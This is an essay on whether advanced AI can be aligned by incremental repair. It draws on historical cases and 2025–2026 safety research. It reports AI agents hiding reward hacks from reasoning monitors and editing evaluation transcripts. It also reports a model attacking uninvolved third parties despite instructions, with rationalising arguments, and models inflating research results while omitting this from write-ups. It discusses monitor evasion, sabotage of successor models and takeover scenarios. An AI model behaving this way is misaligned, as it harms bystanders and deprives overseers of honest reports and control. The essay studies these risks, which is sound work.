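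So in 1987, the plan was more specific for some uses than for others. Governments had a named technique for spray cans, plausible but untested candidates for refrigerators, and a search process for electronics. In that search, companies would lose their markets if they found nothing, the law set a deadline, and expert panels reviewed the science and technology so that governments could tighten the limits, which they did in 1990 and 1992. One family of replacements later turned out to be a powerful cause of global warming, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too. This process fits Lindblom's description of muddling through, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

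A third case looked at least as promising at the start. In April 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Researchers had the virus, later named HIV, in the laboratory, along with money, talent and an obvious need. They also had a technique that had recently worked against hepatitis B, which was to make a vaccine from the virus's surface protein. Four decades later there was still no licensed HIV vaccine. The virus mutates so fast that antibodies against one version often don't work against the next, and its genes stay hidden inside the patient's own cells.

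In 1996 doctors began to control HIV with combinations of drugs. A moderate can count this as one more partial fix that took over when the expected one failed, but by then AIDS had killed millions. The researchers in 1984 did worse than the electronics makers in 1987, even though they had more specific reasons for hope, because the virus could change in ways that defeated new treatments. The electronics makers had no such problem when they looked for new ways to clean circuit boards.

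### The dangers people lived to study

All such histories have a selection problem. If 1,000 civilisations each face three deadly dangers, with an even chance of finding a fix for each one in time, about 125 will survive all three. If the chance is 99 percent, about 970 will. Historians in every surviving civilisation will find three dangers and three rescues, so they can't tell from that record whether their ancestors were safe or lucky.

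Philosophers disagree about how much survival alone counts as evidence. If it does count, it favours the safer hypothesis by 970 to 125, or nearly 8 to 1. Those who think it cannot count, because nobody would have been there to observe the alternative, would leave the odds unchanged.

The problem is severe only for dangers that leave no one to write the history. A wheat shortage or a thinner ozone layer would have left plenty of historians to write about it, as they have about famines, epidemics and collapsed fisheries. For dangers like these, the distortion comes from which cases people remember and choose as examples. People retell Crookes's warning because it makes a neat story, just as Hirschman wrote about the projects that recovered. To count fairly, someone would have to take a list of warnings drawn up before the outcomes were known, pick out those that had no visible solution at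 the time, and see how many ended badly. Karnofsky relies on the result of such a count in his comment but doesn't provide one.

For the largest dangers, near misses are more informative than survival. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Decades without nuclear war look less reassuring given that they depended at one point on one man's judgement. Karnofsky's nuclear example supports his claim that luck can be enough, but gives little reason to expect that we will stay lucky.

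### When piecemeal repair works

Differences between the cases help explain their results. People can repair something bit by bit only if they notice when it fails. Cook's operators stay safe because they can sense when a system is approaching its limits, and circuit board makers could test whether a board was clean. People must also survive the failure well enough to try again, and they need time between failures. If engineers take two years to find and correct a fault, and their company releases a new version every six months, four versions will go out with the fault.

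What people learn from one version must also apply to the next. The chemistry in a large plant is the same as in the smaller one before it, so BASF's engineers could build on each success. Repair is much harder when something works against it, as HIV does by mutating. The virus does this without intention, and an opponent that could plan would be worse. Finally, somebody needs a reason to adopt the fix. DuPont had promising refrigerants for years but didn't pursue them until a treaty created a market.

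| Condition | Nitrogen for wheat | Ozone layer | HIV vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are visible | Yes, in harvests and prices | Only to instruments, and late | Yes, though each trial takes years |
| Failures are survivable | Yes | Yes, at the levels reached | For humanity, but not for millions of patients |
| Failures are spaced out | Over decades | Over decades | Partly; infections spread while trials ran |
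| Fixes carry over | Yes | Mostly, with a side effect on climate | Often not, because the virus changes |
| Nothing works against the repair | Yes | Yes in nature, though producers resisted at first | No |
| Someone has reason to adopt the fix | Yes, farmers would pay | Yes, once governments set limits | Yes |

Three cases cannot show that every condition is necessary, and the ozone layer was protected even though most people could not see the damage. Molina and Rowland made up for that by using chemistry to predict the damage before anyone had measured it. The conditions are more useful as questions to ask about a new danger than as a score. Karnofsky does not assume that AI will meet them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he explains why people can't rely on solving AI's problems gradually as they come up, the way they usually do with new technology.

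## Whether advanced AI allows repair by trial and error

Developers already repair AI systems bit by bit, by releasing a model, finding out what it does wrong and training the next one differently. Many moderates hope this can continue until systems are superhuman. That would require people to notice failures, survive them and correct them before new ones arrive, with fixes that keep working as systems improve. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is encouraging about some of these conditions and worrying about others.

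### Seeing the failure

Current models usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer. A person or a second AI can read this reasoning and often catch misbehaviour. One common fault is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by changing the test that checks its work.

Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less common, so anyone who counted only those words would have thought the penalty was working. But the features typical of hacked solutions became 26 percent more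 common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the 26 percent fairly measures the increase in hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80.

Pessimists can cite this as training that hides a problem instead of removing it. But Google's researchers also found the likely cause, which was that the scoring took the model's reasoning into account. In a comparable run whose scoring ignored the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Researchers noticed a fault, traced it to a likely cause and drew a practical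 lesson, as moderates expect.

But leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than Anthropic's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models write out less of their reasoning, a monitor that reads only text will miss more of it.

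Researchers can also inspect the network directly, an approach called interpretability. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of a model to describe internal activity in plain language, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A description that omits something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested without writing so. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and detectors that pick it up.

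These tools are useful, but they do less than interpretability researchers once hoped. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to explain fully how a network works. According to Lindsey, it now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A pessimist can fairly say that researchers still cannot fully explain a network, while a moderate can say that they are responding sensibly to what works. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

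Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, gives a reason why inspecting models' internals could hold up better than reading what they write. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) argues that a more capable model can better fake good behavior during a test but is not clearly better at keeping the deception out of its own thoughts. Soares, by contrast, expects inspection tools to fail once a system starts to think in new concepts. Results from a single model cannot settle this disagreement, but it would help to repeat the test with planted deceptions on each new generation of models.

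Repair by trial and error also requires people to look for errors. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The presence of readable warning signs favours repair, but nobody read them in time. Investigators from the evaluation group METR later found that the agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated. The alterations were small, and METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. Unlike HIV, which escapes treatment by random mutation, these agents had looked for ways to edit the evidence.

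Being able to see what present AI systems are doing makes repair by trial and error more likely to work. The trend in their written reasoning is reducing that visibility, and it is still unclear whether better inspection can make up for the loss.

### Surviving the failure

A second incident happened that July at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm.

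People can survive failures like this and learn a great deal from them. But pessimists also expect people to survive the failures of systems weaker than humans, so each contained incident gives little reason to switch between pessimism and optimism. The important question is whether people will still be able to recover when systems are much stronger.

Hubinger borrows a scale of difficulty from a graph by Chris Olah, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, the Apollo moon programme, or P versus NP, a notoriously difficult question in theoretical computer science. If developers only need to train away faults they can easily detect, he thinks the problem is at the steam-engine end, and he doesn't expect them to fail.

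Some pessimists think a problem that easy could still be fatal, and the history of steam shows why. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and other inventors improved on it for decades. None of these early steam devices needed brakes, and the steam-powered vehicle that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769 had none. He is said to have driven it into a wall. Later builders could learn from a crash like that. If the first crash had killed everyone, nobody would have been left to add brakes, even though they are easy to invent.

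An AI company could make a mistake of the same kind. Suppose it learns to detect and correct every fault in one model, then builds a far stronger one on which the old methods fail. The company's engineers could fix the methods in a week if they knew about the failure, but the new model passes the tests that exposed its predecessor's faults. By the time anyone notices the problem, the model is out of the company's control and the engineers cannot try again.

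The story needs a large jump between the last model that people could correct and the first that they could not. One commenter on Hubinger's post doubts there will be such a jump. The commenter argues that new models require enormous investment and improve only gradually, so no single model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. On this view, developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls.

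Hubinger agrees that one new model probably couldn't take over the world by itself, but he is more worried about sabotage. Developers will probably use each model to help build the next, and a misaligned model could quietly pass its own aims on to its successor. People would survive this at first but might die from it years later, after several more generations of models. Gradual progress helps only if someone discovers the sabotage before then.

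Today's AI systems can be repaired by trial and error. The evidence doesn't settle whether superhuman systems could be, and the steam-engine argument is a good reason not to assume that an easy problem also leaves room to fix mistakes.

### Whether a fix carries over

After the July incident, UK AISI investigated whether other models would behave the same way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which a stuck model could attack a third party unrelated to the task. They ran eight models and read the reasoning of those that did not attack.

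| Model | Runs in which it attempted the attack | Main reason in its reasoning for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
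| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |

Anthropic's more recent models did far better than Mythos 5, and when they held back, they usually had a good reason. A successful fix would produce these results, but the newer models also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore think it would be wrong to confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

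If a new model attacked as often as Mythos 5 when it suspected nothing, and never when it suspected a test, it would have to suspect a test in about 98 percent of runs for suspicion alone to bring the rate down from 60 percent to 1. That is a large share, but it isn't impossible, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, as Opus 4.6 did. The most informative runs would be those in which neither the model's writing nor its internal activity shows any suspicion.

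OpenAI's models, by contrast, got worse. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in pre-release tests, the model attacked more often than its two predecessors. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tools were returning invented results, so it might behave differently in a real setting. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but this is not very reassuring either, because it was mostly held back by practical obstacles that a more capable successor might overcome.

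The investigators also found that a single model's actions could contradict its answers. They recreated the July incident in simulation and added clues that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered, with about four clues, that an attack would be out of bounds and harmful. When it continued the task instead, it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 clues. After they added an explicit note not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

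Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this. They also found that Mythos 5 often wrote poor arguments for treating its target as part of the simulation, and that all of its clearly invalid arguments favored that conclusion. Such arguments make failures harder to detect. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident at the company, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

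Even a fix that worked on every current model might not help with later ones. Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned but thinks they pose only the easy version of the alignment problem. Developers can correct a fault and check the result when a human can read the record of what a model did and tell whether it was acceptable. They lose that check when nobody can follow the system's work. The misaligned models that researchers have studied so far have also been easy to catch, because they wrote down their bad intentions or misbehaved openly in invented scenarios.

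Hubinger worries most about training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. This training rewards acquiring money and influence, so enough of it could produce a system that pursues its own aims consistently over years. Such a system would have a reason to behave well during training so that developers would not change its aims, and the training would then no longer correct them. Early in 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 20 to 25 percent. In November 2025 he wrote that developers had hardly begun to train models in this way, so the good behaviour of existing models was little evidence about this danger.

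He has revised his estimates in response to evidence. He once put the chance of catastrophe from the first stage of training alone, in which a model learns to predict text, at 5 to 10 percent. He lowered that to between 1 and 5 percent after this stage had grown a great deal without producing a system with aims of its own. So lessons from smaller models can carry over to larger ones, and a pessimistic argument can become less convincing without anyone naming a technique for preventing catastrophe.

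The commenter who compared AI to bridges rejects the last step of Hubinger's argument because developers can read a model's reasoning and inspect its internal activity as well as observe outcomes. Hubinger welcomes inspection but answers that finding a fault does not mean developers can correct it. If they train a model until the detector stops flagging faults, they may only teach it to escape detection. The Google training run gives that reply some support, although it penalized the model's written reasoning, not its internal activity.

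A fix is more likely to carry over if it removes the cause of a fault. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If this method lets developers predict a fault before they train a model, they will depend less on catching it afterwards. Current evidence on transfer counts against relying on fixes to visible behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether fixes to the causes will do better.

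### Whether there is enough time

An AI model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated in November 2026 that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. The tasks are mostly about software, so the time horizon doesn't measure a model's ability to deceive its developers or resist correction.

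At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. UK AISI discovered its incident on July 28 and published its first findings about the alignment failures behind it on October 23. At that rate, the horizon grew by about 70 percent between those dates. The investigators worked quickly, but they were still explaining the behaviour of Mythos 5 when Anthropic already had newer models for them to test.

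Moderates reply that steady growth still leaves time to learn. In some early pessimistic scenarios, AI passed through the whole range of human ability almost at once, but the commenter on Hubinger's post expects this to take between 5 and 20 years. If each model is only slightly better than the last, it should have similar faults, which developers can correct before they become dangerous.

Hubinger objects that progress is smooth but exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. Another commenter pointed out that this depends on the unit. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially when measured in hours, but linearly if each doubling counts as one step. Some scales that combine many benchmarks have also shown roughly steady gains. Graphs of capability don't show how much harder each new model is to oversee, so neither side can use them to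 settle the question.

It is more useful to compare the time it takes to repair a fault with the time before a model with new faults replaces the old one. Faster progress could shorten both, particularly if AI systems help with the repairs. More models and more users also mean more small failures to study each year. But someone has to act on what those studies find, and competition gives companies a reason to release the next model before doing so. The July incidents did create some pressure to make repairs, and UK AISI rebuilt its security and monitoring afterwards.

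At the present pace of AI development, the short time between large steps makes repair by trial and error harder. Time is also the condition that people can change most directly. A company or government that waits six months before the next large step gains six months for repairs, even without any new idea about alignment.

### Whether a safe transition stays safe

Even if people repaired each failure in time, they might lose later. Arnold's *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes most of what moderates hope for: superhuman systems are fairly kind, experiments on weaker systems reveal much about them, and defences stop most attempts to seize power. But it also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment and that no government or coalition controls the whole world. Arnold guesses that most biological humans would still die, or have to give up their humanity, 10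 to 80 years later.

The argument is about competition. People can copy and modify digital minds easily, and some will try to spread and gather resources. There is plenty for everyone at first, but when the unclaimed resources of the solar system run out, the minds that gather the most will outnumber the rest, and any that hold back for the sake of slow, weak humans will lose ground. One expanding lineage could be enough to start this process. Digital minds would also think and reproduce very fast, so the process might take years rather than the ages biological evolution would need.

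Kindness might not be enough to resist the temptation, either. Arnold describes playing Factorio, a video game about building factories on an inhabited planet, and trying to leave its native creatures alone. The only oil he could find lay under one of their colonies. Finding another field took him a long time, and the experience helped him better understand how empires come to take what they want. A video game isn't evidence about AI, but Arnold also cites real cases, such as the division of Africa among European powers, in which ordinary human values did not protect weaker peoples.

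Small risks add up. If safeguards have a 1 percent chance of failing permanently each year, they have a 90 percent chance of lasting 10 years but only a 45 percent chance of lasting 80. But if repairs halve that yearly risk every decade, the chance that the safeguards never fail is about 82 percent. So imperfect safeguards don't make disaster inevitable if people keep improving them fast enough. Arnold in effect claims that competition would push the risk up again, and nobody has yet watched advanced AI systems compete for decades.

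One of several readers who replied to the post asked what a person in 1712 could have done on seeing an early steam engine and wanting its consequences to be good. The reader argued that this person might have foreseen trains, but not nuclear weapons or the internet, and that a detailed plan for a permanently good future would have failed or made things worse. The reader also feared that a power strong enough to prevent all of Arnold's dangers would be an inescapable tyranny. They supported muddling through because they saw no alternative, and would not say that it made a good outcome likely.

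Another reader thought that AI systems might turn out to be aligned even if nobody had a method that justified confidence in advance. Arnold replied that his post did not argue against that possibility. A third reader pointed out that if a region of space can be defended against any attacker, humans who lose the competition could keep their home and lose only the rest of the universe. This reader doubted that such a defence is possible. The post also considers whether superhuman systems might agree among themselves to stop the competition. Arnold thinks they could, but only if those that care about anything humans value are still strong enough to enforce the agreement.

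Arnold says he is very unsure about this, and he conceded a point to the reader who wrote about 1712. An earlier draft of his post had said that there is no safe way to muddle through. He dropped that claim because people might muddle through to lasting safeguards, and he has no plan of his own for reaching them that doesn't involve some muddling. Long-term stability therefore remains an open question. A moderate can still hope that repair will keep working, but has to explain why the risk would keep falling after AI systems become stronger than the people repairing them.

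## Hopeful scenarios that do name a mechanism

Several accounts published from 2022 to 2025 describe how people might align a superhuman system, and most of them name methods that could do it, so it is false that hopeful scenarios never name a technique. A more accurate criticism is that the named techniques mainly cover the first systems of roughly human ability, which are then supposed to find whatever their successors need. Whether this is a serious weakness depends on how well AI systems can do research that people cannot easily check.

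### Possible lucky breaks

In 2022, Akash and Thomas published *Possible miracles*, a deliberate attempt to think in the opposite direction from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. It lists 19 developments that might avert disaster. Four concern people. The field then had fewer than 300 researchers, so a newcomer might see what they had all missed, or better mentoring might produce the missing idea. Nine are reasons why alignment might be easier than it looks. For example, networks might become easier to interpret as they approach human ability because they would start to use human concepts. The other six would buy time. Companies might agree to slow down, deep learning might stall, or engineers might copy researchers' brains into computers, where the copies could work a thousand times faster.

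The items differ greatly in how much they specify. "A new paradigm might replace deep learning" states only a possibility. The hope for newcomers outlines a search process, but doesn't explain how the searchers would know they had succeeded. One item combines named techniques (interpretability, training on deliberately difficult cases, and penalties for bad behaviour) but gives no reason why they would still work on a superhuman system. Several of the nine reasons for easier alignment would also fail together if good behaviour did not survive a jump in capability.

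Akash and Thomas gave no probabilities for the ideas and said they were not particularly confident in any of them. Akash was uneasy about the word "miracle" because it suggests a chance below 1 percent and encourages people to wait. They meant the list to suggest projects, and it works better for that than as evidence that things will go well.

Karnofsky explained his countermeasures in more detail in 2023. Developers would train some AI systems to make the best case they can that another system is dangerous. Human judges would investigate a random sample of these accusations in depth, and training would reward the important and correct ones. Developers would also look for situations that make their own systems behave badly, so that they could train the behaviour away. They might also train a system by penalising signs of dishonesty in its internal states. Karnofsky admits that this could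 teach the system to disguise those states, but thinks disguise may be too hard for a system of roughly human ability.

If these methods worked, trustworthy AI systems would greatly outnumber untrustworthy ones, and they could do research. Karnofsky suggests several ways this might end well. The systems might find an alignment method that needs few resources and works at any level of ability. They might demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict monitoring. Or they might find and fix security holes so quickly that even a very capable misaligned system could be contained. So he names techniques for the first stage, but for the second he relies on the systems' search for a solution or on political action. He accepts that only months might separate human-level systems from far more capable ones.

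### Training that already works

The simplest proposal is to continue with the methods that companies already use. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that alignment will happen by default. In his account, a model picks up human ideas of good and bad behaviour while learning to predict text, and a little further training pushes it towards the good. This should keep working because each aligned model can help supervise the next, which is easy to align since it has learned the same ideas.

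Garriga-Alonso based the argument on experiments. In one, a simulated trading agent made an illegal trade under pressure from its colleagues, but almost never did so when its instructions strongly discouraged it. In another, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and the rate of lying fell from 25 percent to 5 percent. He also argued that current models were not clever enough to hide a plot from anyone reading their reasoning, and that nobody had seen a model plotting to take over the world.

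Readers gave less flattering examples. One showed a chatbot inventing quotations from a scanned document it could not read, then inventing more when he insisted on real ones. Another pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 percent of the time, even when it was told to report them as impossible. Garriga-Alonso thought the invented quotations showed unreliability more than ill intent, but said they made him slightly less confident in his view.

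UK AISI's replay of the July 2026 incident is a bigger problem for him, because Claude Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after the investigators told it not to. Confusion about what people wanted doesn't easily explain this. Ordinary training clearly produces models that behave well most of the time, and newer Claude models did much better in similar tests. But the proposal depends on good behaviour continuing once a system is strong enough to gain from behaving badly, and no experiment has tested whether it would.

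### Each system aligns the next

In *Superalignment*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI alignment researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner set out what he called the default plan for muddling through. The plan begins with AI systems somewhat better than humans. People can judge some work they could not have produced, just as a reader can assess in hours a paper that took months to write. AI assistants can extend this ability, for instance by pointing a reviewer to one suspicious line in a million lines of code.

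Aschenbrenner hopes that honesty learned on easy questions will carry over to hard ones, where nobody can judge the work even with help. He and his colleagues studied a small-scale version of this problem by having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Good behaviour carried across only part of the gap in ability. Lie detectors, readable reasoning and tests with deliberately planted faults would catch some of the remaining problems.

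If all this made the first systems trustworthy, companies would run millions of copies as alignment researchers, which would work out how to align the vastly superhuman systems that came next. In case alignment failed, companies would keep the systems on isolated computers, have other models monitor them, and remove dangerous material, such as biology, from their training data.

Of these proposals, Aschenbrenner's comes closest to an end-to-end plan, because he covers every stage and admits where many of the parts could fail. He expects AI assistants to help more with work that is too long for people to check than with work that is too deep for people to understand. He also expects systems to stop reasoning in readable English before the process is over. The step from human-level to vastly superhuman systems might take less than a year, and given the stakes, he calls muddling through "in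 some sense a terrible plan". He also doesn't specify what method researchers would use at the decisive point.

Joshua Clymer describes that handover in more detail in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In his first story, developers train agents of roughly human ability on narrow tasks under close supervision, then give them very wide powers and tell them to prevent an AI takeover. The agents must keep following instructions even when they could seize control themselves. Clymer calls this the "god emperor test" and thinks most humans would fail it, but he finds it plausible that agents trained by ordinary methods would pass. Thousands of copies, working at ten times human speed, would then build a slightly more capable successor that they could trust, and the successor would do the same.

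Clymer is optimistic mainly because instruction-following already generalizes well beyond the examples used in training. Models that learn to follow instructions when answering questions in English also follow them in other languages and when programming. He also disputes the pessimists' comparison with evolution. People invented birth control, but most still want biological children, so what evolution selected for has carried over better than the comparison suggests.

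His second story requires less of the first agents. Suppose developers can still check machine-learning projects that would take a human expert 12 months. They train an agent on such projects and ask it to build another that reliably follows instructions on 24-month projects. After several rounds, agents could also be trustworthy in fields such as diplomacy. A weaker agent could train a stronger one by having many copies of itself grade one long project together. It could also give the stronger agent forecasting questions about past events, looking up the answers but keeping them hidden from it.

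Public models are still far from the starting point of this scenario. A 12-month project takes about 2,000 working hours, while METR's longest time horizon for a public model is 27 hours. Closing that gap would take a little over six doublings, or nearly two years at the present rate, and even then the agent would complete such a project only half the time.

### Whether the first step assumes the answer

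The commenter Vaniver objected that Clymer's first step assumes that somebody has already solved alignment. Developers can reward good behaviour only if they can recognise it. In an early experiment, a simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because that was easier than holding one and the human graders could not tell the difference. Vaniver fears that arguments about whether an alignment plan will work have the same problem, because an agent could learn to write convincing arguments more easily than correct ones.

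Clymer replied that no step requires anyone to oversee a much smarter system. If superhuman systems are building enormous structures in space in 2035, a slightly weaker system will have trained them, a still weaker one will have trained that system, and people will not be checking their work. The chain starts with a system that is not much smarter than its human developers and does no more work than they can evaluate. Clymer accepts that people must align this first system themselves.

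Clymer's reply answers the worry about people trying to supervise something far beyond them, but it doesn't show that the first system will be trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, which would make it too dangerous to trust. Clymer thinks it is enough to have many agents that can each do a year of ordinary research, on projects like those they trained on. Another reader pointed out that even ordinary research takes general reasoning, and that an agent capable of it could also ask why it should follow instructions at all. Clymer himself says it could go either way whether early human-level systems will scheme against their developers. That uncertainty is enough to undermine 98 percent confidence in takeover, which was his aim, but it doesn't make success likely.

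The chain could also fail later. Vaniver observed that some alignment is lost at each step. If alignment has a 98 percent chance of surviving each step, it has an 82 percent chance of surviving ten and a 36 percent chance of surviving fifty. But in Clymer's second story, each system is better aligned than the one that built it, so the losses should shrink. If the chance of failure starts at 2 percent and halves at every step, the whole chain has about a 96 percent chance of holding, however long it is.

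Vaniver doubts that the faults would shrink, because more capable systems have new kinds of faults. Teaching a model not to invent facts does little to stop it flattering its users. Programmers likewise fix old security holes while new features open others, so the total never stays at zero. Clymer answers that the number and ability of the overseers would grow along with the systems they oversee. If Clymer is right, using each model to help align its successor should make faults rarer and easier to correct over the next few generations.

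| Account | Mechanism for the first human-level systems | Mechanism for superhuman systems |
|---|---|---|
| Akash and Thomas | Anything from a bare possibility to named techniques | Mostly bare possibilities |
| Karnofsky | Named techniques | A search process, or government monitoring |
| Garriga-Alonso | A named technique, present training | The same technique, with each model supervising the next |
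| Aschenbrenner | Several named techniques, with backup defences | A search by AI researchers |
| Clymer | A named technique, present training | A search by each system for a way to align the next |

### AI systems as the searchers

Three of these accounts leave the hardest part to AI systems acting as researchers. That makes sense only if the systems can do such research and people can tell when the research has succeeded.

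*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen, which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

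The write-ups were more worrying than the results. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would make a useless method look better, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate their scores. Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. The human method was probably in the training data of the newer GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest by partly rebuilding that method without acknowledging it, but still fell short of the original result. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

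Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a broader set of skills. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed what the agents wrote. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

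The agents mainly lacked judgement. They proposed sensible directions, similar to those the human authors took, but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the $3,000. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the studies. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but the failures were clear.

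AI does much better when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues mention several tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, including using weaker models to train stronger ones, a small-scale version of the alignment problem that Aschenbrenner's group studied. So AI systems can already make progress on a piece of alignment research once somebody has defined a score to improve, though people still have to decide whether the score measures the right thing.

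Inside AI companies, the share of research that AI leads is growing quickly. Anthropic published a way to track it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家. "Led" roughly means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

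The estimate is based on about 15,000 tasks from Anthropic's internal records, rated by copies of Claude. It measures how Anthropic divides its work between people and AI, but not how good the results are or how much alignment research Claude leads. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an experiment on Claude's judgement at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice of what to do next matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026, people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

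These trends support the hope that AI will soon be good at research, but they are less clearly good news for alignment, because AI that does research also speeds up the arrival of systems that need aligning. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing research. Companies have many ready-made scores for capability but few trustworthy ones for alignment, so AI help may well benefit capability more. Aschenbrenner raises this worry about his own plan.

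### A mechanism or a postponement

Saying only that "AI systems will find the method" postpones the question of how things go right. The claim describes a search process once someone specifies which systems will do the work, why anyone should trust them, how people will check the results, and how much time there is before a stronger system arrives.

The hopeful accounts are weakest on how people would check an alignment scheme designed by an AI. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, compares such a scheme to banking software from a contractor the bank doesn't trust. Verifying 90 percent of the code would not make the money 90 percent safe, he says, because one hidden flaw is enough to put it at risk. Yudkowsky adds that people have spent ten years failing to settle whether he or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is right, although both are human and, he believes, honest. Aschenbrenner's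 point that judging work is easier than producing it is true of many papers and programs, but it is less certain for a scheme that an untrustworthy system might have designed to look good.

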